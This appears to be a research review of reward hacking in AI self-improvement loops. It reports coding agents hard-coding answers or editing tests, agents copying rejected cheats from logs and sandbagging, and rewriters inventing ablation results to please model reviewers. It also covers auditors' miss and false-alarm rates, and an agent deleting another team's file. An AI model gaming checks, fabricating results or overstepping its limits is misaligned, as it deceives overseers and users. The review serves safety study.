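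Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% (133 of 408) did so in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid attributed the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. A self-improvement loop uses the same acceptance rule, even if its instructions don't state it.

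When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, a model reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". Many loops let the agent read a log of earlier attempts, including failures, so the next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass. Removing such entries from the log would be a simple precaution, although Vaid did not test it.

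Vaid did test whether warnings reduce cheating. In one comparison, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced that to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted in the record, when 82% of the agents still cheated.

The habit also carried over to new work within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Loops that start each round in a new session may therefore be somewhat protected from this carryover.

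These experiments put agents under unusual pressure. Every problem had a test that honest code must fail, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The models also differed widely. After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for the agents in many of the experiments, rose from 44% to 96%.

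### Who can tell that an agent has cheated

Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests and model judges as ways to detect cheating on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agent could read, edit and run every file in its folder, including the test script and most of the test cases. The researchers held back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem. They also recorded any change to the test files and had several models judge the finished program. People then reviewed everything these methods flagged.

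On problems with a sound test suite, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the cases that the reviewers had confirmed. The hidden tests added little, since only seven of the fourteen programs that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one were reward hacking. Three others were rough heuristics, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics also passed every test, including the hidden ones.

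This comparison counts it as an error when a hidden test rejects an honest program, which is right if the goal is to catch cheating. But a self-improvement loop should reject any wrong program, honest or not, so for that purpose those four rejections were correct. A judge that identified honest work perfectly would have accepted all four programs.

The judges' clean record also rests on only 12 confirmed cases, all from short contest programs. People reviewed mainly the programs that some detector had flagged, so a hack that fooled every detector would have counted as honest work. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude models as judges on a collection they had built, in which every pass is a known violation. The judges caught 86% to 89% of violations on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. Some agents justified following the wrong test by appealing to compatibility with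 older versions, and the judge accepted this. The two studies agree fairly well after accounting for code size.

Newer auditors are better, and false alarms have become their main drawback. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ran several models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When allowed to flag 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching the remaining cases brought many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not yet suitable where almost every case must be caught.

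Cheating is usually rare, so even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged runs are innocent. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve a cheat and the auditor finds them all, it also flags 49 innocent runs, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. A person who has to read every flagged run will spend most of the time on innocent ones. A loop that simply drops flagged candidates loses one honest candidate in twenty, which usually does little harm. The greater risk to the loop is the cheats that the auditor misses, because they can become the incumbent.

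*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for judgement by planting loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. It detects only hacks that use a planted loophole. ImpossibleBench also needs no judgement, because any pass on its tasks is a violation, whatever method the agent used. It cannot count cheating on tasks that an honest program could pass.

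### When the outside test is wrong

Outside tests also contain errors, even after experts screen them. Zhang and colleagues summarise the audits of SWE-bench. In one, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid repair, and discarded 68.3% overall. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

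Some effects that researchers measure with this benchmark are smaller than the number of faulty tasks, which is 26. For example, telling agents whether to write extra tests changed the result by at most 13 issues. Faulty tests affect both sides of such a comparison, so part of the error cancels, but not necessarily all of it.

The system that runs the tests can also fail. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official checker ran its tests in an environment that the agent's work could modify, then accepted their output. A hidden test run in such an environment no longer counts as an external verifier.

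Agents also cheat more when externally supplied tests are faulty. Gabor and colleagues found that 9 of their 154 problems had test suites that rejected valid answers, for example by accepting only one pair of numbers when many were correct. On those nine, Codex hard-coded expected answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. On the problems with sound tests, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and zero, respectively. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result agrees in direction with ImpossibleBench and Vaid's experiments, with agents much more likely to cheat when they cannot pass honestly.

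The advantage of an outside test in a self-improvement loop is that its errors stay the same from round to round. Developers could find the bad SWE-bench tests for this reason, and could repair them because someone other than the agent owned them.

### Visible gains that held up

Some loops that optimize a visible score make real progress. The clearest example is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten faults in a small language model, such as deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time, and read the scores on a shared leaderboard.

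On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Beating the untrained model is a modest standard, because it shows that some of the gain survived but not how much. Still, many of the KernelBench optimisations would have failed to meet even that standard.

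Several features of the set-up probably explain the difference. The agents saw scores and never saw test examples, much like the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, whose reused scores also stayed honest. The score itself was hard to raise in one place only. For each benchmark, the researchers computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

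They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks from different sources. A method that closes 40% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 27% and a geometric mean of zero. The variety of benchmarks mattered because, in a separate trial, agents that optimised against a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise. A method also had to cause no clear loss of general abilities, and a model had to approve its code before training began.

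A second check, after each run, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One of these re-runs was the only flagged method to reach the top three on its leaderboard. Agents also tried, without success, to copy a benchmark's format into their training data and to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review, so it was judging its own work, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

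A method that does well on a hidden benchmark can still fail in use. In an earlier Anthropic project, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance at stake in seven days. The agents did better, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that their results disappeared in production.

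### Current cheating rates

Rates from 2025 are for models that their makers have since replaced. In December 2026 several news outlets, including TechRadar (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*), reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

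InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the share of runs in which models cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

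Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than gaming a test. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the definition covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

Two other tests from 2026 found less spread between models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates across 13 models ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking exercises with set rules. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese account (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).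 Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case.

| Source | When | How an agent could cheat | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | October 2025 | Pass a test that contradicts the task | GPT-5: 76% on repairs and 2.9% on contest problems, with one wrong result in the tests |
| Gabor and colleagues | November 2025 | Hard-code answers or edit test files | 0.7% to 2.1% for three agents on sound problems |
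| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | May 2026 | Take shortcuts in multi-step tasks | 0% to 13.9% for 13 models |
| 茄子, on the UK test | July 2026 | Break the rules of a hacking exercise | 7.8% to 14.1% for five models |
| Vaid | November 2026 | Pass a faulty test with forbidden code | 7% alone; 33% in teams told that passing means acceptance |
| Gray Swan | December 2026 | Game the score, defeat the purpose or cross a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% for 20 models |

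The rows do not form a trend because each test gives models different opportunities to cheat and counts different acts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but cheated in about one in 25 Gray Swan runs. The results suggest that the best current models rarely cheat on ordinary tasks, and that a model's cheating rate on one test poorly predicts its rate on another.

Lower cheating rates also make auditing harder. If 0.8% of runs involve cheating, an auditor that catches every cheat and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs is correct in about one of every seven flags. Lower rates would also close only part of the gap between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench, where most failures involved no deliberate cheating. Zhao and colleagues tested models from early 2026 and found smaller gaps in stronger models, so current models would probably do better. But even the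 strongest model they tested scored higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

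## Experiments in which a text is revised to please a model reviewer

Zhao and colleagues had written hidden tests, so they could show that visible scores were inflated. Essays and research papers have no such tests, so to find out whether revision has improved a text, researchers have to compare the model reviewer's score with the opinion of human readers, or at least with the score the same reviewer gives the unchanged text.

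### A judge that shares the writer's history

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) made the first kind of comparison in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays students had written for college applications. One session of a language model scored an essay on a rubric covering conventions, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall mark from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. A second session of the same model rewrote the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, counting the original.

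The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays on the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so a grader could not tell an early draft from a late one. The same model also graded every version in a fresh session, and the writer did not receive these scores.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge inside the loop scored the original essays about as the humans did, but gave the edited versions much higher scores. The human scores did not rise with them, and fell in the last round. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. It was the same model with the same rubric, so a constant bias toward its own prose cannot explain why the scores from the judge in the loop moved away from the human scores.

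The more likely cause is the history that the judge shared with the writer. The researchers varied whether the writer and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

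A judge given three rounds of history did not detectably inflate its scores when the writer was given only one. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the judge gives higher scores to essays that follow its earlier advice, but with only 23 essays, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

This result supports the option in *ARIS* of starting the reviewer afresh each round, but it does not show that a loop can safely select by a fresh reviewer's scores. The fresh judge in the essay experiment had no influence on the revisions, so it worked much like a hidden test. Once a loop selects by a fresh judge's scores, the writer is revising to please that judge, and the judge may stop agreeing with human readers.

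Humans and the judge agreed most on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell towards the end. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap between human and judge scores was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date, and the improvement from one to the other suggests that current models would do better.

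In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 conference abstracts ten times, with instructions to keep the content and leave good sentences alone. At the most deterministic setting, the first round changed about 6% of the text. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts, and chose the tenth every time.

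The scores look too high. Gemini's average mark for conciseness rose from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 between the first revision and the tenth, although most of the abstracts barely changed after the first two rounds. A judge biased toward later drafts would give the same marks. The model that revised the abstracts was not shown the scores, so it could not have exploited them. No human graded the results, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would be a stronger check.

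The behaviour still occurs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser raised its score by opening every written explanation with boilerplate full of keywords the judge rewarded. But nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and blind human graders.

### Ten rounds of edits and ten rounds of none

No humans graded the revised texts in *Review Arcade*, but it has the best control for noise of these experiments. The study used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main computational linguistics conferences. ACL 2025 had accepted about two thirds of them. In each of ten rounds, a model reviewed the paper, and then a model made one edit to address one of the criticisms. The reviewer saw only the current version, and its instructions stayed fixed. Some other systems change the reviewer during the search.

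The researchers used Qwen-3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and tried three sets of editing instructions. The constrained setting allowed only superficial edits. The default setting neither forbade nor invited deeper changes. In the adversarial setting, the editor was instructed to get the paper accepted by any means, including inventing evidence. For comparison, the reviewer also scored the unedited papers ten times. The table compares the first score with the last, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

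| Setting | Scored lower | Scored the same | Scored higher | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Constrained | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

After ten rounds of surface edits, 36% of the papers had a higher score, but 27% scored higher with no edits, so the 36% alone is not strong evidence that the reviewer is easy to please. The edits added about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and cut the share whose scores fell by about six. The effect size of 0.20 is small by the usual rule of thumb.

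So many scores moved because the reviewer was inconsistent. The researchers tested four models with five sets of instructions and ran each combination three times on each paper. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers. Qwen-3.6 was the least consistent, giving differing scores to between 52% and 85% of papers, depending on the instructions.

The edits still had an effect after allowing for this noise, and it was largest for papers that the conference had rejected. In the constrained setting, scores rose for 42% of rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 26% and 29% with no edits. Among accepted papers, scores rose for 33% and fell for 24%. Rejected papers probably had more problems that an editor could fix by rewriting.

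The adversarial setting did surprisingly badly given what it allowed. The editor nearly always chose to describe new experiments or baselines, whether or not anyone had run them, and this raised scores less than explaining existing points more clearly. The researchers suggest that the additions made the papers inconsistent and that the reviewer lowered its scores as a result. They also suspect that safety training kept the model from outright fabrication, since it rarely used the more aggressive options, such as improving the numbers in a results table.

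### Gains that include luck

The control with no edits matters even more for a loop that keeps its best version. *Review Arcade* compared first and last scores, so random increases and decreases roughly cancelled. A loop that scored an unchanged paper ten times and kept the highest score would show an improvement for many more than 27% of papers.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports its gains using the best-scoring revision of each paper. Its system revised 30 papers over five rounds, using the original conference reviews first and a model reviewer's comments after that. The average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revisions, all of which scored at least 6, compared with 12 of the originals. If the reviewer's score for an unchanged paper varies with a standard deviation of half a point, and all five revisions are equally good, the best of the five will score on average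 about 0.58 above their true average by chance, which is half of the reported gain. The real noise could be smaller or larger, and the revisions may well have helped, but the size of the improvement can't be determined from the best scores alone.

Choosing which papers to revise can have a similar effect. In the simulated conference that Li and colleagues ran, only papers that had scored below 6 were revised. The average score then rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written ones. Some of those papers had scored below 6 because the first review happened to be harsh, so a second review of the same text would have produced part of the rise. By the third round, the reviewer had accepted every model-written paper, but acceptance is easier when a paper can be resubmitted until it passes.

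Revising in response to the reviews raised scores by 0.30 to 0.36. When the same team reworded human-written papers without changing their content, scores rose by 0.25, so most of the gain from revision might have been possible without addressing any of the criticisms.

### One rewrite of sixty papers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used stronger models and a single rewrite. They picked 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random, gave each one to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 along with a model's review of it, and told the model to address every weakness and aim for a score of 10. A model reviewer then scored the new version. The experiment covered 24 combinations of four versions of the instructions, two rewriters and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

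Averaged over all 24 combinations, the score rose by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was significant in nearly all of them. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter for every reviewer. GPT reviewers tended to reward the rewrites more than Claude did, which the researchers link to self-preference.

The researchers did not have the reviewer score unedited papers a second time. This matters less for the average score than it would for the share of papers whose scores rose. The researchers chose the papers at random and did not pick the best of several rewrites, so chance should have lowered about as many scores as it raised. The average rise of 0.45 is therefore probably real.

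Baumann and colleagues call the practice paper laundering and argue that it changes a paper's style but not its science. As part of their evidence, they count hedging and emphatic words. For each paper, the rewriter added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed about 29. It added about 34 emphatic words, such as "robust", and removed 23. These changes are minor in a paper of several thousand words, and more hedging is not obviously flattery, since a reviewer may rightly object to an overstated claim.

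The researchers found stronger evidence by comparing the two versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were to style, with more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the paper's contributions. But one paper had gained an ablation study (an experiment that removes or varies one part of a method) with invented accuracy figures. Another had a new theorem that the original did not support with a proof. A third had a section answering reviewers' questions in general terms. One change was arguably good, a new section on effects on society in a paper about making undetectable deepfakes.

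The invented ablation is a predictable result of the set-up. The instructions told the rewriter to add any comparison the reviewer had found missing, but the rewriter had only the text and could not run experiments, so it could only leave the criticism unanswered or make up a result. Such criticisms are common. In the study by Li and colleagues, 56 of the 230 complaints about the model-written papers concerned something that rewriting could not supply. A loop that revises text until its reviewer is satisfied puts the writer in much the same position as a coding agent facing a test it can pass only by cheating.

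Model reviewers that read only the text are poor at resisting writing meant to please them. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that fabricated papers reached acceptance rates of up to 82%, and that model reviewers often accepted papers after flagging concerns about their integrity.

### Why the two studies disagree

The default instructions in *Review Arcade* draw on those of Baumann and colleagues but omit anything that might lead to more than cosmetic changes. The paper reports no significant gain from them and concludes that laundering does not work without more guidance. That is a little too strong, because the result fits a small gain about as well as it fits none. Under the default setting, 31% of papers rose and 25% fell, with a p-value of 0.012. This missed the paper's threshold of 0.001, which was strict because there were twelve tests.

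It is also unclear which instructions produced which result. In the appendix, the instructions labelled "constrained" closely follow the wording that Baumann and colleagues used, with added bans on lies and on changes that would need new experiments. Those labelled "default" ask for minor edits meant to game the review. This seems to conflict with the description in the main text. If the appendix labels are correct, the instructions modelled on the laundering study raised scores most, and the two studies largely agree. If the labels are swapped, the studies still disagree. The researchers have published their code, which should show which labels are correct.

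Other differences could account for the gap even if the main text is correct:

- **Permission to add content.** The laundering instructions asked for missing comparisons, extra analysis and new citations. But the adversarial setting in *Review Arcade* also allowed new content, and its effect was small, so permission alone explains little.
- **Amount of change.** One study rewrote the whole paper in a single pass, while the other made one edit per round. A full rewrite can make an addition consistent with the rest of the paper, which might prevent the inconsistencies that seem to have hurt the adversarial setting.
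- **Strength of the models.** GPT-5.4 was a better rewriter than GPT-5.1, and a 35-billion-parameter model is probably weaker than either.

I suspect the last two matter most, but no experiment has varied them separately. An easy test would be to run the original laundering instructions on the larger set of papers, with unedited papers as a control.

### When a clearer paper counts as flattery

One objection to both studies is that the edits may simply have improved the papers. *Review Arcade* does not settle this. Most of the edits that raised scores clarified a point or restructured the text, and the researchers say that whether this is gaming depends on how far human reviewers look past the surface. Baumann and colleagues accept that a model can make a paper more readable, but reply that laundering involves no new experiments, aims at the reviewer's preferences, and leaves authors responsible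 for content that nobody has checked. They also found that the rewritten papers had become more alike.

The first part of that reply is weaker than it appears. An editor who wants only a higher score may still write better sentences, which help readers whatever the editor's motive. Without new experiments, the research has not improved, but the revision may still have made the paper easier to understand.

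What a loop uses the score for matters more than the editor's motive. If a loop is choosing between two drafts of a paper about the same results, clarity is one of the things it should select for, and an edit is flattery only if it appeals to models and not to people, or if it makes the paper less accurate. If the loop is choosing between two research ideas, each written up as a paper, an edit that makes one paper clearer can make the weaker idea win, even if every human reader would agree that its paper reads better.

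Scoring each quality separately helps to tell these cases apart. *HLER* (2026), an automated system for empirical economics, tracked its model reviewer's scores through revision in 12 runs. The overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and the credibility of the causal argument by 1.4, but novelty rose by only 0.3. Honest revision should produce roughly this pattern, because rewriting does not make an idea newer. The reviewer most often asked for further robustness checks, which require new analysis as well as new wording. A loop that chooses between ideas could give more weight to scores that rewriting barely changes, such as novelty. However, it would still rely on the model reviewer to judge novelty, which participants in the AAAI-26 trial considered one of the weak points of model reviews.

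A simple precaution would be to have the same model polish both papers before the reviewer compares them. The abstracts in Wu and colleagues' study settled after two or three rounds, so polishing might give both papers most of the easy gains in style. None of these studies tried it, and it would not help with invented results.

### Blind grading of both versions

A second model reviewer is a weak substitute for human readers. *AppliedScientist* used one to score its original and revised papers, found the same upward trend, and took this as a sign of genuine gains. But in the laundering study, rewrites by GPT models also raised Claude's scores, and some of those rewrites contained invented results. GPT-5.1's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for the same paper correlated at 0.49, while model and human scores correlated at 0.15, about the same as the 0.14 between two humans. Because the two models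 agreed with each other more than with people, a rewrite that appeals to one will tend to appeal to the other.

*Review Arcade* says the best way to measure the effect of such edits would be to have people grade both versions of each paper without knowing which is which, but considers this virtually impossible. That is true if the reviews have to come from the same conference under the same conditions, but too pessimistic about hired reviewers, since Pan and colleagues ran such an experiment on essays.

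The number of reviews would be large but manageable. In the ACL data, the scores of two human reviewers for the same paper had a correlation of 0.31. Suppose that one person reviews each version, and that the rewrite improves the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation. The number of papers needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × (1 − 0.31)) / 0.2]² ≈ 270

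or about 540 reviews. With fewer papers, a rewrite that helped a little would often look like one that did nothing.

*APRES* comes closest to this test. People saw an original paper and its model-revised version side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the one they preferred. Three people judged each of 364 pairs. The majority preferred the revised paper in 287 pairs (79%), and all three did in 174. In the model's own scores, papers that reviewers had clearly accepted gained much less than borderline and rejected ones, which suggests that the revisions mainly fixed presentation problems.

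This is good evidence that revising towards a model's score can please human readers too, and evidence against such gains being mostly flattery. But a side-by-side comparison draws attention to the differences between two versions, which after a rewrite are mostly in the writing. A reviewer who sees only one version has to judge the research as well. The result might also depend on the system, since the laundering instructions pushed the rewriter harder to add content.

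*ARISE* (2025) had four experts grade five model-written survey articles before and after revision, using the same rubric as its model reviewer. The average score rose from 70.2 to 83.7 out of 100, and all five surveys improved. Organisation and explanation matter more in a survey than in a research paper, because a survey reports no experiments of its own. With only five articles, all from one system, the result is weak evidence about research papers.

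Blind graders could judge whether a paper had become clearer or more convincing, but they would have no more access to the experiments than the model reviewer had, so an invented ablation might well persuade them. Someone would also have to compare each version's claims with the record of what the researchers ran. A loop that keeps its experiment logs could do part of this automatically by rejecting any revision that introduces a result that is not in the logs.

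## Experiments in which the judge changes along with the system

In most of the revision experiments, the reviewer stayed the same while the writer adapted to it. A fixed reviewer's score stops being useful once every candidate passes, as with a perfect self-score in the Atari experiment. Some research groups therefore let the judge change during the run. This removes that limit, but the experiment still needs a way to keep the judge's verdicts tied to the quality of the work. The experiments differ mostly in how they do this, and the first has no mechanism for it.

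### A model that trains on the programs it approves

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained four small code models on their own programs. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, then trained on 5,000 of them selected by a gate. One regime instead had no gate and kept every program. Another applied fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiled. In the third, the model judged its own programs, for example by how much more probability it gave the label "good" than "bad", so the judge changed with each round of training.

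The effect of a gate on the training data has a simple form. Suppose that the model writes program c for task x with probability p(c | x), and that the gate accepts it with probability r(x, c). The accepted programs then follow the distribution

q(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the overall chance that the gate accepts a program for that task. Acceptance therefore reweights the programs that the model already writes and adds nothing new. If 30% of the programs are correct, and the gate accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then 27 + 7 = 34 of every 100 programs pass, and 79% of those are correct.

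Suppose the gate drifts until it accepts 95% of correct and incorrect programs alike. The constant r cancels against Z, so q equals p, and only 30% of the accepted programs are correct. Song and colleagues prove more generally that if a gate gives the same acceptance probability to everything the model is likely to write for a task, training with the gate is identical to training without one.

The proof applies to any gate, including an outside check, which filters nothing if everything passes it. By the fifth round, the compile check accepted 90% of the programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the models. Those programs did compile, but a self-judging model can reach the same acceptance rate with programs that are still broken.

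The table gives the percentage of problems solved before the first round and after the fifth, on two sets of short Python problems. The first figure in each cell is for HumanEval+ and the second for MBPP+.

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile check | Own "good or bad" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
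| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

Every regime ended far below its starting point, but the ranking of the gates is much less clear. On HumanEval+, three of the four models did best when they judged themselves, while on MBPP+ two did best with no gate. The gaps are small. SantaCoder solved 17 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems after gating itself and 12 without a gate, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers reversed a fifth of an outside gate's decisions, the model kept slightly more of its HumanEval score than with the intact gate.

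Song and colleagues describe the "good or bad" gate as the clearest case of a rubber stamp, because its scores rose while the model's benchmark performance fell. They don't tabulate those scores, and the gate's acceptance rate could not rise because it always kept the top-scoring quarter of programs. Their tables do show a rise for a related gate, which kept the programs most predictable to the model. With SantaCoder, that gate accepted 16.7% of programs in the first round and 23.5% in the fifth, while the share of MBPP+ problems solved fell from 14.3% to 3.2%.

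After five rounds on Qwen2.5-Coder, 32% of the programs that the self-judging model accepted ran successfully, compared with 33% with no gate and 90% with the compile check. This is the best sign that self-judging had stopped filtering.

The paper concludes that stable retraining needs outside verification, but its experiments with outside gates don't show that. The gates checked whether programs compiled, how long they were and how much they repeated, but none tested whether a program did what it should. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 5% of the training programs with fresh, verified ones. The model then kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% without the fresh programs and 36% with no gate. A strong outside verifier might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

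The reweighting formula doesn't explain the decline either. If each new model reproduced its training data exactly, training without a gate would leave the model unchanged, and any gate that favoured correct programs would improve it every round. The damage must come from what the formula leaves out, such as the small sample and the rare programs missing from it. Song and colleagues suggest that repeated training concentrates the model's output on fewer kinds of program. If each round stretches the variation 10% more in one direction than in the next direction, the ratio of the two variances grows 2.6-fold in five rounds. This calculation assumes the stretching without deriving it.

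A loop that edits programs or papers but not the model's weights would avoid this decay. It would still be vulnerable to the constant gate, in which the judge approves every edit, good or bad.

The same paper gives a condition under which a model's verdicts can replace outside ones. If the model's acceptance probability is always within ε of the outside reviewer's, and the outside reviewer accepts at least a share z > ε of the model's work, then the total variation distance between the two sets of accepted programs is at most ε / (z − ε). With ε at 5 points and z at one half, the distance is at most about 0.11. If the outside reviewer would accept only a tenth of the work, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. A model judge therefore needs to be most accurate on tasks where good work is rare.

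### The case for changing the judge

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* argues for changing the judge, starting from three properties that a score needs: it should be easy to produce at scale, capture what the user intends, and hold up when a model optimises against it. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. A model judge is also easy to run at scale and can consider the whole request, but a stronger model learns to exploit it. Expert reviewers understand the request and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

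This scheme slightly overstates the reliability of all three methods. Agents in ImpossibleBench passed tests by editing them, model reviewers judged novelty poorly, and two NeurIPS committees disagreed on half of the accepted papers. The main point still holds because combining the methods leaves fewer gaps than relying on any one of them.

The Qwen Team's work on coding agents also shows why one round of repairs isn't enough. After the team closed the obvious leaks in its training environments, agents that tampered with tests solved 47% of tasks, below the 60% average, but agents that searched for a finished solution solved 72%. The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored what agents did as well as what they produced. Across three software benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved without hacking rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

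In that case, people did the rebuilding. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), which describes a newer system for general readers, argues that evaluation should improve automatically, at the same pace as the system it measures.

### A judge that trusted labels can replace

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built the Red Queen Gödel Machine and described it in a paper of the same name. It is a practical version of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change helps, but it relies on measured results instead of proof. The name also refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

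The system keeps an archive of versions of one codebase. Each version contains a worker, such as a coder or a paper writer, a judge for that kind of work, and a meta-agent that can edit all of it. The run is divided into epochs, and within each epoch one fixed judge grades every worker. Meanwhile, the search produces new judges and scores them on an anchor, a set of examples with trusted labels. For paper reviewing, the labels are real accept-or-reject decisions on human-written papers. For proofs, they are human grades.

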